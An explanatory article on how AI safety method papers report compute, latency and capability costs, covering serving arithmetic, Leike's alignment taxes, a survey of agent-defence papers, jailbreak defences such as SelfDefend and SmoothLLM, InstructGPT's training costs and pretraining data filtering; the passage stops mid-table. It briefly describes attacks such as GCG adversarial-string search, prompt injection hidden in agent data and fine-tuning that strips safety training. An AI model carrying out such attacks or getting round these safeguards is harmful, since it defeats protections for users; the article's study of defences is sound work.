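# Reporting compute, latency and capability costs in AI safety method papers

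## What a safety method can cost, and how each cost is measured

In machine learning, a safety method is any technique that makes a system less likely to do harm, whether through its own faults or through misuse. For large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the usual methods include extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, smaller models that screen inputs and outputs, and procedures that generate several answers and keep the best one. Researchers commonly judge a safety method by its attack success rate, the share of attempts to make the system misbehave that succeed. But the method also uses computation, time and memory, and sometimes makes the system less capable. These extra costs, compared with the same system without the safety work, are usually called the alignment tax.

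*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's behaviour through its pretraining data, points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to build in and reduces general capability only slightly. A company that uses an expensive runtime check pays for it on every request, and its customers can move to a rival that doesn't use one.

### One request, from prompt to answer

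*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) divides the handling of a user's request into three stages. In scheduling, the request waits in a queue. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each one back in to produce the next.

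Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. In prefill, the chip processes hundreds or thousands of tokens together, and its arithmetic units are the bottleneck. Attention, the part of that arithmetic that relates every token to every other, quadruples when the prompt doubles in length. In decode, the chip has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory for each new token, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. The system also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which saves computation but uses memory. *Taming the Titans* (2025), a survey of LLM serving, describes this trade-off.

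*Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures showing that memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, limits decode speed for a single user. A model with P parameters needs roughly 2P floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOPs a second, enough for about 22,000 tokens. But each token requires reading all the weights, which take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip's memory delivers about 2,000 gigabytes a second. Each read therefore takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 145 tokens a second, under 1% of the rate the arithmetic units would allow.

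Serving systems close most of that gap by batching requests. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) explains that batching spreads the work of loading the model over many requests, since each pass through the weights produces the next token for every user in the batch. Memory limits the batch size because it has to hold every user's cache. When Lian and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model on eight chips, output rose until about 128 sessions were running at once, at which point the caches had filled the memory.

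A safety method can add work at almost any stage of this process. Safety instructions placed before the user's prompt lengthen prefill. A classifier that screens the request adds a second model, which runs before the main one or alongside it. Reasoning about safety before answering adds decode steps, and consulting another model at every token makes each step slower. A check on the finished answer runs after decoding. Any second model also takes up memory that could have held other users' caches, so the batch can shrink even when no individual user notices a delay. A method that acts only during training may affect none of this.

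### The measures

Training compute is the total number of FLOPs that a developer spends to train a model, or to apply a safety method during training. The developer pays it once per model. Inference overhead recurs with every request. It is the extra computation the method adds when the model answers, as a percentage of a stated baseline:

inference overhead = (computation with the method − computation without it) ÷ computation without it × 100%

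Many papers print the plain ratio instead, so that 1.5× means an overhead of 50%.

Latency is the time a user waits, and it comes in several forms. Time to first token matters to someone watching a chat window. Time per later token decides whether the text then flows or stutters. Time to the full answer is what counts for a code completion that is useless until it is whole. For all of them the natural measure of a method's effect is a difference, in seconds:

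extra delay = latency with the method − latency without it

A paper that reports slowdown only as a ratio can badly mislead readers about the wait. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2025) timed six defences against attackers who try to learn whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One of them, MemGuard, solves a small optimisation problem for every query and took 198.8 times as long as the undefended model. But the undefended model was a small classifier that took 0.14 milliseconds per query, so MemGuard added about 28 milliseconds, which no human user would notice. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which steers a language model during generation by mixing token scores across models, slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of only 5.07, but the wait per answer rose from 3.3 seconds to 16.9.

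The ratio still matters to the server's owner. If a server handles queries one at a time and each takes 199 times as long, it processes about 0.5% as many per hour.

Forough and Haddadi's timings also show why training and inference need separate figures. SELENA, a defence that trains many sub-models and then distils them into one, took 2.61 times as long as normal training and added no time at inference. HAMP, which replaces the model's confidence scores before returning them, added no training time in their table, but its second pass doubled the time per query. SELENA therefore takes less total time than HAMP only if the model serves enough queries for HAMP's second passes to add up to more than 1.61 normal training runs.

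The percentage increase in output from a safety method also depends on the traffic. Agrawal and colleagues summarise Azure records from 2024 in which the median answer was 41 tokens long in conversation and 8 in coding. Adding 40 tokens of safety reasoning before each answer would roughly double the output for the median conversational answer and multiply it by six for the median coding answer.

Throughput is the number of tokens or requests that a given set of hardware serves per second, and it is the measure most closely tied to spending. If a method lowers throughput by 20%, the developer needs 25% more hardware to serve the same traffic (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Latency and throughput also trade off against each other. Lian and colleagues found that very tight limits on the wait for the first token, compared with no limits, reduced throughput by 15% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, 40% at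 32,000 and 60% at 64,000. A developer can therefore offset some of the delay that a safety check adds by running smaller batches, but this lowers throughput.

The size of the loss depends on how busy the machines are. In the same study, at a more ordinary latency setting and with the longest prompts, the loss was 20.4% under a load of automated agents meant to saturate the machines, and 1.9% when requests arrived with human-like pauses. Timing a safety method on an idle machine could therefore easily understate the loss.

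Capability delta is a model's score on useful tasks with the safety method minus its score without it, so a loss is negative. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order and calls the result the alignment tax, so a loss is positive and a gain is negative. *SAVeR²* (2026), a training method for models that reason step by step, sets the tax at zero whenever the score holds or rises. If safety training raises a coding score by three points and lowers a mathematics score by three, the average tax is zero when the coding gain counts as negative, but 1.5 points when that gain is set to zero before averaging. The two papers also start from different models, one from a pretrained model and the other from a model that can already reason, so the same tax would mean different things in each.

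Ordinary benchmarks can miss false refusals, which users notice immediately. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a system blocks or declines. Even a low rate can affect many requests when traffic is high. If a service with a 1% false refusal rate receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, it refuses almost 10,000 harmless ones, about ten for every dangerous request it receives.

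### Computation without delay, and delay without computation

Most of the confusion between overhead and delay comes from when the safety check runs. Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, an open-source component for running safety checks around a model, offers three arrangements. If the check finishes before the model starts, the user waits for both in turn. If they run at the same time, the user waits for whichever takes longer. If the check runs after the answer has been sent, the user waits only for the model, but the check can no longer stop that answer.

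In this example, a model with 10 billion parameters receives a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes an answer of 500. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, this takes 30 trillion FLOPs. If the first token appears after 0.3 seconds and each later one takes 20 milliseconds, the answer is complete at about 10.3 seconds. A developer could add either of two checkers. The large checker, which is the same size as the model and runs on its own hardware, processes the prompt and writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. This takes 24 trillion FLOPs and 4.3 seconds. The small checker, with 100 million parameters, examines the prompt and the finished answer in 0.1 seconds.

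| Arrangement | Inference overhead | First token reaches the user | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 0.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Large checker, before the model starts | 80% | 4.6 s | 14.6 s |
| Large checker, beside the model, answer held until the verdict | 80% | 4.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Small checker, on the finished answer | 1% | 10.4 s | 10.4 s |

Running the large checker beside the model nearly doubles the computation but doesn't delay the full answer. The small checker adds almost no computation, but the user sees no text for ten seconds. Which method ranks best therefore depends on the measure, and efficiency researchers have found the same when ranking whole models.

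OpenAI's software kit for building agents (models that use tools on a user's behalf) runs the check in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the check fails, so it recommends blocking, where the agent waits for the check to finish, when starting the agent would be too expensive or too risky. Blocking usually saves little computation. If the check stops one request in a hundred, blocking saves about 1% of the main model's work. It matters more when the agent could do something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

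### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, divided these costs into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. Later writers still use this scheme, which he set out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), a December post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

A performance tax is any loss of capability in the aligned model compared with what the unaligned one would have had. Leike counted lost uses as well as lower benchmark scores. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors and was harder to use for some legitimate purposes. The competitors were more widely adopted, though he noted that this was only a correlation. The development tax covers researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. For InstructGPT, the version of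 GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, his rough estimate was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and he thought most of that effort would not grow with the size of the model. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to get from a pretrained model to one aligned enough to release. He estimated it at about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the end of 2022, once OpenAI could reuse data and code.

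This scheme has no obvious category for latency or throughput. A runtime check that slows every answer without making any of them worse fits only if "performance" is defined broadly enough to include speed.

Kokotajlo's earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) made a similar distinction between performance, cost and date. But it compared a system with its competitors, while Leike compared a system with an unaligned version of itself. A model can therefore have no alignment tax by Leike's measure and still be less competitive than another system.

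The burden of a tax depends on both its rate and the size of what is taxed. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But if AI systems do the alignment research for a new model, and the untaxed cost of that research is 1% of the model's development cost, a 1,000% tax raises the research cost to only 11% of the development cost.

### Turning lost performance into compute

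A loss of three benchmark points doesn't show what it would take to recover them, so Leike proposed measuring the extra inference compute needed to do so. If an aligned model scores below the unaligned model's score of Z and needs T% more compute per answer to reach Z, the alignment tax is T%. Interpretability researchers use a related method to convert performance losses into pretraining compute.

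Leike's examples use best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the best. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task to match the old score, its compute doubles and the tax is 100%. If it needs best-of-4 on only 10% of tasks, the other 90% still take one sample each, so the total is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original compute, and the tax is 30%. Leike calculated 40% by multiplying 4 by 10%, and a reader objected in the comments on *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

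If the original budget already covers the first sample, the tax is (n − 1) times the share of tasks, so best-of-4 on 10% of tasks adds 30% rather than 40%. Leike's best-of-2 example counts this way, with one extra sample per task. The 40% figure is correct for a system that answers every task once, discards the tenth of its answers that it finds poor, and draws four new samples for each of those tasks. A reader who sees only "best-of-4 on 10% of tasks" cannot tell whether the first sample counts as one of the four.

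Even the 100% overhead for best-of-2 is correct only if the second sample takes as much compute as the first. With the 1,000-token prompt and 500-token answer used above, a server that caches the shared prompt processes 2,000 tokens instead of 1,500, an overhead of 33%, not counting the compute needed to choose between the answers. The server can also generate the two samples in parallel, so that the user waits hardly longer than for one.

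A more serious limit is that the conversion works only if more compute restores the lost performance. A model that has learned to refuse a harmless question may refuse it in all four samples, and then no value of T makes up the loss.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) applies the same idea to a different safety property, how easily a monitor can spot misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. The researchers found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match the capability of a larger one at low reasoning effort, and be easier to monitor. They use "monitorability tax" for both the extra inference compute at comparable capability and the small loss of capability compared with spending the same compute on the larger model. Both measures are sensible, but they have different baselines and units, and neither includes the added latency, which the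 researchers expressly left out.

A poorly chosen baseline can also make a method look better than it is. If a check adds one second to the full answer, the slowdown is 50% when the unprotected model takes two seconds but only 10% when it takes ten. Agrawal and colleagues describe a common form of this problem in research on serving systems, where a team carefully tunes its own system but leaves the competing system on default settings.

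## How often safety papers report their costs

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 92 papers on defending LLM agents by what each paper measures, providing a detailed count of cost reporting in this one branch of safety research. The survey's current version covers work up to May 2026.

| What the paper gives | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security, utility, tokens and latency together | 18 | 19.6% |
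| Security and utility | 23 | 25.0% |
| Security and compute | 15 | 16.3% |
| Cost only in qualitative or theoretical terms | 36 | 39.1% |

"Utility" here means how well the agent still does its ordinary work, which is what a capability delta measures. "Compute" loosely means tokens used and time taken, and a paper doesn't need a FLOP count to qualify.

The first and third groups together contain 33 of the 92 papers, so 36% quantify computation or delay. Slightly more, 41, quantify utility, and only 18 do both. For about four papers in five, a developer couldn't weigh the gain in safety against both the lost speed and the lost ability.

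The 36% may understate how often safety papers report their costs, because some of these papers have no experiment whose costs could be measured. The largest group includes conceptual work, such as arguments for zero-trust design (in which every part of a system verifies what it receives from the others). Shahriar and colleagues also cite RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing web messages, as an example of cryptographic defence. If none of the 36 papers in the largest group had an experiment, excluding them would raise the share to 33 of 56, or 59%. A fairer rate is probably between 36% and 59%.

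Still, many of the papers without figures must describe something that costs money to run. Shahriar and colleagues labelled the 92 papers by type of defence, and 49 of them involve LLM-based monitoring, in which a second model examines the agent's inputs or proposed actions. Running a second model always takes extra compute. Even if all 33 papers with compute figures were monitoring papers, another 16 monitoring papers would have none, though a few of those may be conceptual too.

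### What the reported figures look like

A paper can count as reporting its costs without giving a developer enough information to calculate the overhead. The survey by Shahriar and colleagues lists figures for six systems, including IPIGuard, which protects agents against malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. IPIGuard brings the attack success rate below 1%, uses 14,605 tokens and 13.88 seconds per task, and keeps utility at 67.7%. The survey doesn't give the same figures for the agent without IPIGuard. The token overhead would be 22% if the unprotected agent used 12,000 tokens per task, but 192% if it used 5,000.

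Two of the other systems don't really have an overhead to report, because their figures cover an entire security job and there is no undefended version to subtract. PhishDebate, in which several models argue over whether a website is fraudulent, takes about 37.5 seconds. ProvSeek, which investigates attacks from system records, takes about 30 minutes and 440,000 tokens. For two of the six systems, the financial cost column contains only the word "low" or "high".

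Shahriar and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these figures, because they come from different tasks, workloads and hardware. But one of their main findings is that stronger protection "consistently costs latency and tokens". That is plausible for defences that make extra model calls. But measurements that can't be compared with each other are weak support for "consistently", and one of the six systems, a small filter called PPA, takes about 0.06 milliseconds and uses no extra tokens.

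### How the survey chose and sorted its papers

Shahriar and colleagues searched four large repositories for work published since January 2023 that matched both a term for agents, such as "LLM agent", and a term for security, such as "attack" or "jailbreak". They also searched the proceedings of leading security and AI conferences by hand and followed citations to and from the papers they had chosen. They accepted both preprints and peer-reviewed work, and ended up with 274 papers, of which 123 concern defence. They left 31 of the 123 out of the cost analysis because those papers neither propose nor evaluate a defence technique.

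One author labelled the defence papers, another checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements. The team has released the full table, with 43 fields for each paper, so anyone can challenge a label. They give their rules for two difficult judgements, including whether a threat is specific to agents, but not for the four cost groups. It is therefore unclear whether a single timing in an appendix counts as reporting latency, or where they would put a paper that measures security, utility and delay but doesn't count tokens.

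None of the four groups includes training compute, although all of a defence's overhead can occur during training. The privacy defence SELENA, for example, would appear to have no overhead if judged by tokens and latency. A paper on retraining an agent's model to resist attacks could fall in the security-and-utility group, with no runtime overhead to report, while omitting its one large overhead, the training compute.

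The search also excluded general work on LLM safety that doesn't deal with agents, so the 36% can't be assumed to hold for safety fine-tuning, unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge), interpretability, or scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check). The rate in those fields could be higher or lower. GPT models appear in 237 of the survey's 274 papers, and OpenAI charges for them by the token, so many agent researchers can at least check a bill, which someone who fine-tunes an open model on a university cluster may never receive.

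### Papers on attacks

The survey's 86 papers on threats to agents show a similar imbalance. The headline result in 66 of them is an attack success rate or an equivalent score. Only 19 of those 66 also give a utility figure measured under the same attack, and only 14 papers report the attack's token use or latency.

A developer needs to know that last cost even though it falls on the attacker and so is not an alignment tax. If a defence left the attack success rate unchanged but made every attempt cost a hundred times as much, many attackers would give up, yet the success rate alone would show no benefit.

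Attack success rate means different things in different papers, which makes it hard to compare defenses by the added compute, added latency or lost capability per percentage point of protection. In WASP, a test of agents that browse the web, attacks hijack the agent in up to 85.7% of cases but achieve the attacker's final goal in only 16.7%, and either number could appear in an abstract as the attack success rate. Shahriar and colleagues found two papers that both report an average of 84.30%, but one averages over 13 models and the other over three areas of application, and they count different events as a success. Papers also rarely use the same test sets. Of the 124 benchmarks and datasets in the threat papers, 93 appear in only one paper.

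Shahriar and colleagues recommend three additions to standard reporting:

1. Authors should state what counts as a success and out of how many attempts, and should give the end-to-end success rate beside any rate for an intermediate step.
2. They should measure utility under the same attack.
3. They should report the cost of both attacks and defences in tokens and latency.

The third would close much of the gap for defences that run while the model is answering, but it would still leave out training compute and throughput. A token count is also hard to convert into compute without knowing the size of the model that processed the tokens. In the earlier example, the large checker needs 100 times as many FLOPs per token as the small one.

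### Four defences marked as missing a cost

There is also a much smaller tally for jailbreak defences, which protect chat models against prompts designed to get round their safety training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven of these defences under common conditions. They also tabulated which side effects earlier papers had evaluated, and marked inference cost as missing from the original papers on four defences:

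- Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.
- SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt.
- SelfDefend, which has a second model check the prompt while the first one answers.
- ICD, which adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt.

The mark for SelfDefend is right for the paper that Zhang and colleagues cite but wrong for its successor. The cited paper is a short vision paper from February 2024, *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*. In it, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim that the delay for normal prompts is negligible, but they give no timings. They argue that the checking model only has to output the word "No" when a prompt is harmless, which takes very little time. They tested three jailbreak prompts and one harmless prompt by hand on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they list a cheaper and faster checking model as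 future work.

The full paper, *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, June 2024), made negligible delay a design objective and measured it in seconds. With GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the checker, more than 95% of normal prompts had no extra delay in three of the four configurations. The average extra delay for jailbreak prompts was 0.06 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 0.35 seconds with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues then trained their own checkers from Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. With these checkers, the average delay for normal prompts was at most 0.01 seconds, and the longest delay for any type of attack fell from 1.56 seconds to 0.39.

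These latency figures are useful, but readers can infer very little about computation from them, as with the large checker in the earlier example. In one test, the checker and the model it protected were both 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. With the 1,000-token prompt and 500-token answer used earlier, the main model processes 1,500 tokens and the checker at least 1,000. The checker therefore adds at least 67% to the inference computation, although Wang and colleagues measured a delay close to zero.

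*SmoothLLM* (2023) also reports more than the mark suggests. An appendix gives running times of 3.5 to 4.5 seconds per prompt, depending on how many altered copies the defence uses. The problem is that the appendix compares these times with those of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply with a harmful request. GCG needs about 90 minutes to find one such string on an A100 chip, or two hours on an A6000. The paper concludes that the defence is "several thousand times faster" than the attack, but its figures give a ratio of roughly 1,200 to 2,100.

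A developer needs to know how long the same prompt takes without the defence. The attack's running time is not a substitute, because an attacker can search once for a string that may work on many prompts and even on other models, while the defence has to run on every prompt, whether or not anyone is attacking. At four seconds each, a million prompts a day would keep 46 machines busy around the clock if each machine handled one prompt at a time.

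The disagreement may be partly over definitions. Zhang and colleagues define inference cost as the extra input and output tokens that a defence uses, which excludes running time in seconds. SmoothLLM's mark could be technically correct under that definition, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the paper has no cost figures. Two of the table's four entries need a qualification, so it is only a rough guide to what the original papers contain.

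SelfDefend's February paper reported no timings and its June paper reported detailed ones, so the same defence can be counted as having a known cost or not, depending on which paper is included. Shahriar and colleagues count papers, and the share of methods with a known cost could be higher than the share of papers that report one.

### Why the figures are missing

Limited hardware, reviewing habits and commercial secrecy are the obvious suspects. The papers above offer some evidence on each, nearly all of it indirect.

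Limited hardware shapes academic work. Wang and colleagues say they trained their checkers with LoRA because they had limited GPU resources. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by adjusting only a small number of added parameters. The shortage affected how they built the defence but didn't stop them from timing it. Zhang and colleagues recorded tokens, latency and energy use on a single server with eight GPUs, so a university group can clearly take such measurements.

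Outside researchers usually can't measure throughput on a frontier model under real traffic. Zhang and colleagues defended only small, open models, and used a closed model just to classify the answers. An outside researcher who tests a defence on GPT-4 can count tokens and time the responses, but can't calculate FLOPs without knowing the model's size. Limited hardware and access could therefore explain why papers lack deployment-scale figures, but not why a paper would leave out its token counts.

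Reviewing habits are harder to judge. Shahriar and colleagues observe that most studies emphasise accuracy and safety over cost, speed and energy use, and the 66 attack papers with a success score as their headline result fit that description. Reviewers could have produced this pattern by rewarding low attack success and never asking about cost, but it would also appear if reviewers asked and authors declined, or if neither group thought about cost. The reviews themselves would be better evidence. Several AI conferences publish them on the website OpenReview, where someone could count how often reviewers ask for cost figures and how often authors then add them.

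Shahriar and colleagues say that organisations develop a great deal of security research, including defensive tools, without disclosing it, and that the gaps they found may be narrower in industry. If so, the count leaves out whole papers, but this doesn't show that companies remove cost figures from the papers they do publish. Companies may well withhold figures that would reveal a model's size or serving cost, though that is conjecture. Academic groups working with open models have no such secrets to protect. Leike's rough estimates for InstructGPT show that people inside a developer have sometimes published costs, at least as percentages.

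A fourth explanation is that running times depend on the machine. It has more direct support because researchers have given it themselves. The appendix to *SmoothLLM* says the main paper focuses on the number of queries because that figure is "hardware-agnostic". Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that their absolute figures depend on the serving system, the batch size and how the server reuses its caches, and ask readers to treat them as relative comparisons. This justifies preferring queries or tokens to seconds, but it is a poor reason to report nothing, since the ratio of a method's running time to that of an undefended run on the same machine carries over to other machines much better than a bare time.

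Authors may also report costs mainly when the figures favour their method. Wang and colleagues present low delay as an advantage of SelfDefend over earlier defences, and the SmoothLLM paper gives running times to argue that its defence is efficient. If this is common, unreported costs are higher on average than reported ones, and a developer who budgets from published figures will budget too little. But the survey's examples also include a system that takes half an hour and 440,000 tokens, so the evidence is mixed. Settling the question would require timing defences with and without published figures on the same machines.

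## Safety work during training: InstructGPT and the filtering of pretraining data

The survey of agent defences had no category for training compute, so its counts don't show how much compute a safety method uses before release. The natural comparison is with pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Two papers, published three years apart, report enough figures to calculate a method's compute as a share of pretraining compute. Both shares are under 2%, but they leave out other costs that were probably larger.

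### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, had learned to continue text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 of these examples.
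2. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A smaller model with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to raise the scores. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting point.

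InstructGPT is a slightly awkward example of a safety method because, during training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions. Its costs are those of making a model do what the user wants, and teaching it to refuse harmful instructions would have added to them.

Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

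| Training run, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 60 | 1.65% |

Adding the last two rows gives 1.8%, but about 1.7% is a better total. The 4.9 petaflop/s-days are for a model that OpenAI trained for 16 passes over the contractors' examples and used as a baseline. The reinforcement learning started from a separate run of only two passes, which should have taken less than one petaflop/s-day.

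### Lost benchmark scores, and what it cost to recover them

Reinforcement learning alone lowered the model's scores on several standard tests. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in ordinary pretraining, training the model on eight passages from GPT-3's original data for every answer it wrote. They call this version PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" refers to it unless they specify otherwise. The scores below are for the largest models, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt.

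| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage), no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
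| HellaSwag (everyday common sense), no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The abstract calls the remaining regressions minimal, which is fair for most of the results with examples in the prompt but not for DROP without examples. In that case, the pretraining data recovered only about 15% of the lost points, and InstructGPT still scored 12 points below GPT-3's 27.5. The no-examples condition is closer to what happens when someone types a bare question into a chat window.

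However, these tests cover a small part of what OpenAI's customers were doing, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their use. On customers' own prompts, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so the capability delta there was a large gain.

The repair seems to have used most of the compute. Eight passages for each of 256,000 answers comes to about 2 million passages. If each filled the model's context of roughly 2,000 tokens, that is 4.2 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so:

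6 × 175 billion × 4.2 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs ≈ 51 petaflop/s-days

The repair would account for 85% of the reported 60 petaflop/s-days. Reinforcement learning without it would then have used about 9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.25% of pretraining compute. OpenAI could truthfully have said that its method used 0.25% of pretraining compute or that it caused only small regressions, but no single version of the model had both properties. Compute and capability figures are only useful together if they describe the same run.

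OpenAI also tried a fix that needed less compute. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers raised the penalty for drifting from the starting model to as much as 100 times its usual strength. This did not fully restore the lost benchmark scores, and it lowered the answers' scores from the reward model.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives an outside estimate of about 0.1% of pretraining compute for the supervised stage and about 0.2% for the human-feedback stage. The total is less than a fifth of OpenAI's own figure. It is close to the compute needed for reinforcement learning without pretraining data mixed in, so the estimate probably omits that data.

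### What the 1.7% leaves out

The largest omission is the cost of labor. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and its researchers screened them, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the hours worked or the total wages. They claim that data collection and compute, "including experimental runs", cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, but don't say what fraction.

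In experimental runs, the team tried five learning rates for the largest supervised model and three for the model that started the reinforcement learning. They also trained reward models with 175 billion parameters, which were unstable, and compared different amounts of pretraining data on smaller models. If all five supervised runs went to completion, that step alone took 24.5 petaflop/s-days instead of 4.9. GPT-3's figure of 3,640 also covers only one training run, so the ratio leaves out unsuccessful runs for both models.

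Leike's estimate of 5–20% in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* includes labour, and is three to twelve times the compute share. He was one of the project's two team leads, but calls the figure a "pretty rough" guess. The estimate is a share of GPT-3's whole development cost, so subtracting the compute share from it would not give the cost of labour.

Fine-tuning's share of compute also reflects the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning used in 2022. It would fall with more pretraining text and rise with longer reinforcement learning. A larger model alone wouldn't change it, because both stages would take more FLOPs per token.

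### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so anyone who can download the weights can often undo the safety training with more fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text related to biological weapons before pretraining could keep a model from learning the knowledge at all. For safety, they measured a proxy, fairly harmless knowledge that tends to go with the dangerous kind, using a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio.

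The team first built a list of suspicious words by using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract specialised terms from 15,231 papers that experts had marked as proxy material. The researchers kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

The first of the filter's two stages searched every document for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This simple text matching runs on ordinary processors, and it cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. The second stage sent the rest to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to recognise proxy material. The model scored each document in chunks, and the filter rejected the document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

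O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, of which 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase called annealing, had more scientific and instructional text. Their strong filter removed everything that the word list caught, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same for the web pages but used the classifier in the annealing phase. For the models trained on filtered data, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

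| Filter | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Proxy knowledge score | MMLU (academic knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on the proxy questions, so both filters removed most of the relevant knowledge. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering gave no protection against an attacker who pasted the relevant text into the prompt. It does not change the model's size, so it adds no inference overhead.

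The capability results are good, though not quite as good as the averages suggest. The weak filter's gain of 1.8 points comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose by seven points. The average of the other three tests rose only from 59.0% to 59.2%. It is hard to see why removing virology would help a model finish ordinary passages, and the table gives no spread across repeated training runs, so the LAMBADA gain may be chance, as may the strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU.

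A loss in ordinary medicine would be harder to see. The word list included "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". On a test set that mixed scientific papers with web pages, it caught 98% of the proxy documents, but more than half of what it flagged wasn't proxy material. The classifier, with a cutoff of 0.5, removed 0.94% of the web pages, about a ninth of what the word list removed. Much of the other text the list removed was probably harmless biology. The researchers tested school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with the proxy questions. A vaccine researcher might therefore notice a loss that the general tests couldn't show.

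### Where the "less than 1%" comes from

O'Brien and colleagues report that their most compute-intensive set-up, which used the classifier on both sets of documents, added 0.83% to training FLOPs. The weak filter added 0.61%. They itemise the added compute, which is unusually helpful because some items depend on corpus size and others don't.

| Job | Share of training FLOPs | Grows with the corpus? |
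|---|---|---|
| Labelling sample documents with Llama | 0.14% | no |
| Generating synthetic data with Llama | 0.42% | no |
| Training the classifier | 0.02% | no |
| Classifying web documents | 0.22% | yes |
| Classifying annealing documents | 0.02% | yes |

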